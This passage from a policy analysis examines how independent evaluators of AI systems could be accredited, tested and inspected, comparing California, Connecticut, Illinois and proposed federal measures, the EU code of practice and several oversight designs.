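| Designation | It may do this kind of work with official standing | Laws in California and Connecticut, but no designated IVOs |
| Certification of individuals | Its staff can design a test and interpret the results | Credentials in AI governance, none in evaluation |
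| Inspection | Its finished work holds up | Only proposals |
| Loss of status | It has to stop if its work is bad | Both states' laws give grounds, but nobody has a status to lose |

The 2025 international standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, meaning a company's policies and procedures for handling AI. There is no equivalent accreditation for bodies that test the AI products themselves. The maker of an AI tutor could earn a management-system certificate from an accredited certifier and still sell a chatbot that gives students every answer.

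The accreditation industry is preparing to expand its work on AI. Britain's national accreditation body has set up a consortium on AI quality with the TIC Council, the trade association of the testing and certification companies that would sell the resulting services. IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies, has joined the consortium.

### What American law requires

California and Connecticut have passed laws on who may evaluate AI, and Illinois has passed one on who must be evaluated. Kalkar and colleagues also describe a bipartisan federal bill called the FRONTIER AI Act and a federal discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

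| Measure | Status | What the evaluator examines | Who evaluates | Compulsory? | Methods, reports and other terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law; rules due by January 1, 2028 | Risks of any AI system or model | IVOs that a state agency designates | No | Applicants propose metrics and methods; IVOs send the state a yearly report |
| California AB 1405 | Law; registry due by January 1, 2029 | Companies that commission a "covered" audit | Registered AI auditors | Registration is, audits are not | The audited company receives a signed report |
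| Connecticut pilot | Law; October 2027 to March 2031 | AI models, for injury, property damage, privacy and other harms | Up to five IVOs that the state approves | No | Applicants propose metrics, targets and protocols |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law; audits begin in 2028 | Large frontier developers, for catastrophic risks | "Competent", financially independent auditors | Yes, yearly | No licensing authority specified |
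| FRONTIER AI Act | Bill, July 2026 | Very large frontier developers, for catastrophic risks | IVOs that the Commerce Department licenses | Yes, twice a year | CAISI would develop evaluation standards |
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June 2026 | Frontier models, for catastrophic risks | IVOs licensed mainly by CAISI | Outlines two audits a year | IVOs immune from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct; overrides some state laws |

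No enacted law requires companies to hire licensed evaluators. California and Connecticut will license evaluators, but companies don't have to hire one. Illinois requires companies to hire auditors, who need no licence. The federal proposals would require companies to hire licensed evaluators, but only for catastrophic risks. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, that the bill Anthropic drafted for Congress would not require evaluators to be licensed.

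California's governor signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to write rules on who can become an IVO and how an IVO can lose that status. The deadline binds only the agency, although Kalkar and colleagues present it as a deadline for the IVOs. The agency must consider an applicant's expertise, handling of conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay the IVO at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Each IVO's yearly report covers its methods, governance and funding, but the law doesn't require an IVO to publish its findings about a particular AI system. An IVO that redacts anything from the report must explain why and keep the original for five years.

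The bill was originally much stronger. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes an early version in which the state attorney general would have designated private organizations to certify AI models. If a certified model then hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. In a later version, analysed by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a new state commission would have written both minimum and advanced standards for AI systems. The final law dropped the presumption and the commission, and an audit now counts in court only as relevant evidence. The presumption would have given developers equally strong reasons to seek certification and to look for the most lenient certifier. Without it, they have little reason to seek an evaluation.

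The companion law, AB 1405, works more like a business register. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reports that from 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit in California without registering, and anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the audited company only while they take part in the audit. An earlier version barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterward. SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. If AB 1405 uses the same definition, the tutor's evaluation probably isn't a covered audit, because it tests whether a chatbot leaves the next step to the pupil, not legal compliance.

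Connecticut's pilot requires the most from its evaluators. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant proposes the risks it will check, the level of risk it considers acceptable, the metrics and the targets, although Kalkar and colleagues describe the harm standards as set by the state. The Department of Consumer Protection then approves up to five applicants. This flexibility could make "verified" ambiguous. If one IVO allowed an AI tutor to give away the solution in 5% of conversations and another allowed 15%, a tutor that did so in 10% would fail with the first and pass with the second, and its maker could choose which one to approach.

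The act usefully guards against lenient targets by letting the state revoke an IVO's approval. The state can do this if a model the IVO verified causes the kind of harm that verification was supposed to prevent, and the harm reveals a material deficiency in the IVO's methods. Companies have a modest reason to take part, because they can use a verification as evidence when someone sues them over injury or property damage, though not when the state brings the case. They lose this benefit if they misled the IVO or ignored a correction it required.

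The pilot may be too short to test any of this before the department has to evaluate it by December 31, 2028, 15 months after the pilot starts. The department must first collect applications and approve IVOs, so few verified models will have been in use long enough to show whether verification prevented harm.

### The European code and the White House accord

The European Union relies on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to make their evaluations of systemic risks valid and reproducible and to use qualified independent evaluators, and the code asks them to give external evaluators free access to their models, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

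Under the code, a qualified evaluator has expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and good information security, and agrees to protect commercial secrets. The developer initially decides who qualifies. It can go without an outside evaluator if its model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already passed assessment, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. The exception for a failed search is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives a reluctant developer a reason to interpret "qualified" narrowly. A public list of accredited evaluators would make that harder, since the EU's AI Office could ask why the developer had turned down everyone on it.

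The AI Act generally lets providers carry out their own "conformity assessments" of systems used for decisions on loans and social benefits. Fortune describes the assessments for high-risk uses, including these two, as external.

In the United States, leading developers have made commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies therefore have to choose auditors a month before the standards are due, when they may not yet know what expertise the auditors will need.

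Neither deadline provides a check on the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance services, so a rule that reserved this work for accredited firms would probably bring it customers, but the gap is real. Kalkar and colleagues class the accord as self-regulation and warn that it could degrade independent verification.

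### How to test an evaluator

A proficiency test is better evidence of an evaluator's accuracy than a list of past clients, because whoever sets the test knows the answers in advance. For the tutor, a test provider could plant 20 conversations with known faults among 200 stored transcripts and count how many the evaluator catches. ISO/IEC 17043 sets requirements for the competence and impartiality of organizations that run such tests.

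A perfect score on a small proficiency test is weak evidence that an evaluator rarely misses faults. An evaluator who misses 14% of faults would still catch all 20 faults planted in a test about 5% of the time, since 0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05. To show with 95% confidence that an evaluator misses fewer than 5% of faults, a provider needs to plant about 60, and the evaluator has to catch every one.

People also take more care when they know someone is testing them. Some forensic laboratories therefore receive made-up cases mixed in with real ones, and Kalkar and colleagues suggest doing the same with AI evaluators. A school authority could help by commissioning what looks like an ordinary evaluation of a chatbot that has deliberate faults. This would be much harder with unreleased frontier models, because an evaluator who works at OpenAI's offices knows whose model it is, so a blind test would need the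 developer's help.

Laboratories can also compare their results with each other, as ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, expects them to do where they can. Suppose five evaluators grade the same transcripts and put 76%, 75%, 74%, 73% and 62% of them at level 2. A common method is to subtract an agreed value from each result and divide by a spread fixed beforehand:

*z* = (result − agreed value) / spread

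With the median of 74% as the agreed value and a spread of 3 points, the last evaluator has a *z* of −4. Test providers usually treat a *z* above 3 or below −3 as a failure. But the outlier may be right. If the other four all overlooked the chatbot's habit of praising wrong answers, the only evaluator who noticed it would fail the comparison. Planted faults avoid this problem because the right answer doesn't depend on what the evaluators report. The international network's joint tests also compared institutes, but their purpose was to improve methods, not to grade the institutes.

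Proficiency tests and comparisons show whether people apply a method properly, but not whether the method works. In forensic science, for example, fingerprint examiners used to testify that their method was practically infallible. In 2016, the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology reviewed studies in which the researchers knew the true answers, and concluded that false matches could be as common as 1 in 306 cases according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. It also found no adequate scientific basis for identifying people by bite marks. Courts therefore had no good reason to rely on a bite-mark examiner's result, even if the examiner had decades of experience and agreed with every colleague.

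Other fields make validation part of regulation. Kalkar and colleagues point to the American drug regulator, which expects data showing that a laboratory procedure suits its purpose, and to the nuclear regulator, whose guidance compares computer predictions of reactor accidents with experiments. For the tutor, a validation study could check whether chatbots' scores predict how well their pupils later do without them. If they didn't, certifying more graders would make the scores more consistent, but the scores still wouldn't measure what pupils had learned.

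The main difficulty in applying ISO/IEC 17025 to AI is the lack of reference materials. A laboratory that measures lead in drinking water can check its instruments on a sample with a known lead content, but no chatbot has a known amount of "support for the pupil's own reasoning". Test providers could build chatbots with particular faults, such as giving the pupil the answer in every tenth conversation. Competence at finding specific faults will therefore be easier to certify than competence at judging overall quality. Kalkar and colleagues would have research laboratories or measurement institutes such as NIST run the validation studies and publish their protocols and test materials for others to replicate. Evaluators would have to disclose when no validated method exists for a question.

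### Three designs for oversight

Brundage and colleagues start by grading audits rather than auditors. Their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. At AAL-1, the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. At AAL-4, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers, but considers AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now.

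The levels would stop a company from describing anything from a few days of testing to a full investigation simply as "audited". They don't measure skill, and an auditor with full access could still misunderstand what it sees. Brundage and colleagues therefore also propose an accreditation programme with endorsements for specialties, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation. The nonprofit is modelled on the American board that oversees financial auditors, and the government would give final approval to the nonprofit's standards. Some of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably be among the first to seek accreditation.

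Kalkar and colleagues propose separating the roles. One organization would write the standards, others would validate methods and certify individuals, and an oversight body would designate IVOs and inspect their work. A separately governed fund would assign and pay the IVOs. The oversight body would conduct no evaluations itself. By that standard, the Great American AI Act's plan for CAISI to license IVOs is hard to defend, because CAISI runs its own evaluations and could end up judging an IVO whose results contradicted them.

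Their proposal is also the most specific about what follows an inspection. The oversight body would accept the evaluation, accept it with corrections, or declare it materially deficient. If a conclusion were unsupported, the IVO would have to pay for reanalysis or more testing. An IVO with serious or repeated failures would get no new assignments and could lose its designation. The drawback is that the system needs many institutions, most of which do not exist. Kalkar and colleagues accept that it would have to grow in stages, with early designations based on expertise and documented quality procedures. Methods would become part of the requirements as researchers validate them.

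The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Neutral assignment would prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and one body would be quicker to set up than half a dozen.

Voluntary participation is a serious weakness. If ten developers could join and the three with the worst safeguards stayed out, the public would get no reports on the companies that most needed an audit. Congress could reduce the problem by making participation a condition of selling AI to the government. The memo also argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more political influence, so private auditors should do the technical work under government oversight. But a federal clearinghouse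 would face the same influence when it decided whom to accredit. Kalkar and colleagues allow for an oversight body outside government, which would be somewhat protected from that influence but less directly accountable to voters.

Evaluators could start using assurance levels now, since they need no new law or institution to state in a report what they had to take on trust. Separated roles with real inspections look the most promising of these designs for finding bad evaluators. The clearinghouse's neutral assignment would also be valuable if participation were compulsory.

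### Immature methods, large firms and checklists

The methods that a licence would certify are still poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what the assessor wants to measure. A law that required today's methods could do lasting damage. If a 2024 law had required developers to report SWE-bench Verified scores, they might still be reporting them, even though the company that created the test has abandoned it.

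This is a strong argument against lists of approved tests. Tech Policy Press proposes such a list for its assessment fund and would let the methods evolve, but someone would have to keep the list up to date. The argument is much weaker against rules about evidence. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a laboratory to show that its method suits the purpose, but lets it choose the method. California and Connecticut also let applicants propose their own methods, and California's agency must regularly review its criteria. Ohio's bill would let the state revoke a licence when an evaluator's methods become obsolete. The rules should also let an evaluator report that the evidence is insufficient, as Kalkar and colleagues recommend. Otherwise, licensing will pressure it to give a verdict that its methods can't support.

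Licensing tends to favour large firms, because much of the cost is fixed. If accreditation, secure computers and paperwork cost $200,000 a year, an evaluator that does four evaluations a year has to add $50,000 to the price of each, while one that does 100 has to add only $2,000. Government fees could make this worse. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports the state agency's estimate that an earlier version of the registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If fees covered all of that and 100 auditors registered, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. The final AB 1405 also exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. These accountants already answer to the state's accountancy board, but knowing how to audit accounts doesn't show that they can test a chatbot.

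Losing small evaluators would hurt quality as well as fairness, because a few similar firms could easily share the same blind spots. Requirements can vary with an evaluator's size. Kalkar and colleagues would accept detailed protocols and conflict-of-interest declarations from a small evaluator in place of a compliance department, and would set aside grants for newcomers. Tech Policy Press' requirement of a track record in red-teaming works against newcomers, because they can't build a record in work that only established firms may do. A proficiency test is fairer if it doesn't cost too much to take.

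The worry that evaluation will become a checklist exercise is the hardest to answer. Brundage and colleagues list it among the most urgent challenges for AI auditing, and Kalkar and colleagues fear that a lucrative market will reduce evaluation to form-filling without scientific rigour. AEF-1 shows how someone can complete a checklist truthfully without disclosing a job offer from the company under test.

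Inspectors can counter this only if they examine the work itself, by regrading some transcripts and comparing the logs with the published numbers. Experience with financial auditors suggests that such inspections find many problems. In 2023, inspectors from the American audit oversight board found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence for their opinion in about 46% of the audits they reviewed. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the board chooses many of the audits it reviews for their risk.

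Random inspections alone would miss too many flawed evaluations. Suppose an IVO completes 40 evaluations a year and four are seriously flawed. An inspector who picks five at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one flawed evaluation, and picking ten raises the chance to 70%. Complaints and high-stakes cases should also trigger inspections.

Inspections can start before the field agrees on methods. An inspector can see that a report claims 150 successes when the logs contain 128, even without a validated theory of good tutoring. SB 813 already requires California's agency to consider poor documentation and misrepresentations in audit reports when it decides whether to suspend an IVO. If the agency writes regular inspections into its rules, it will have a way to find these problems.
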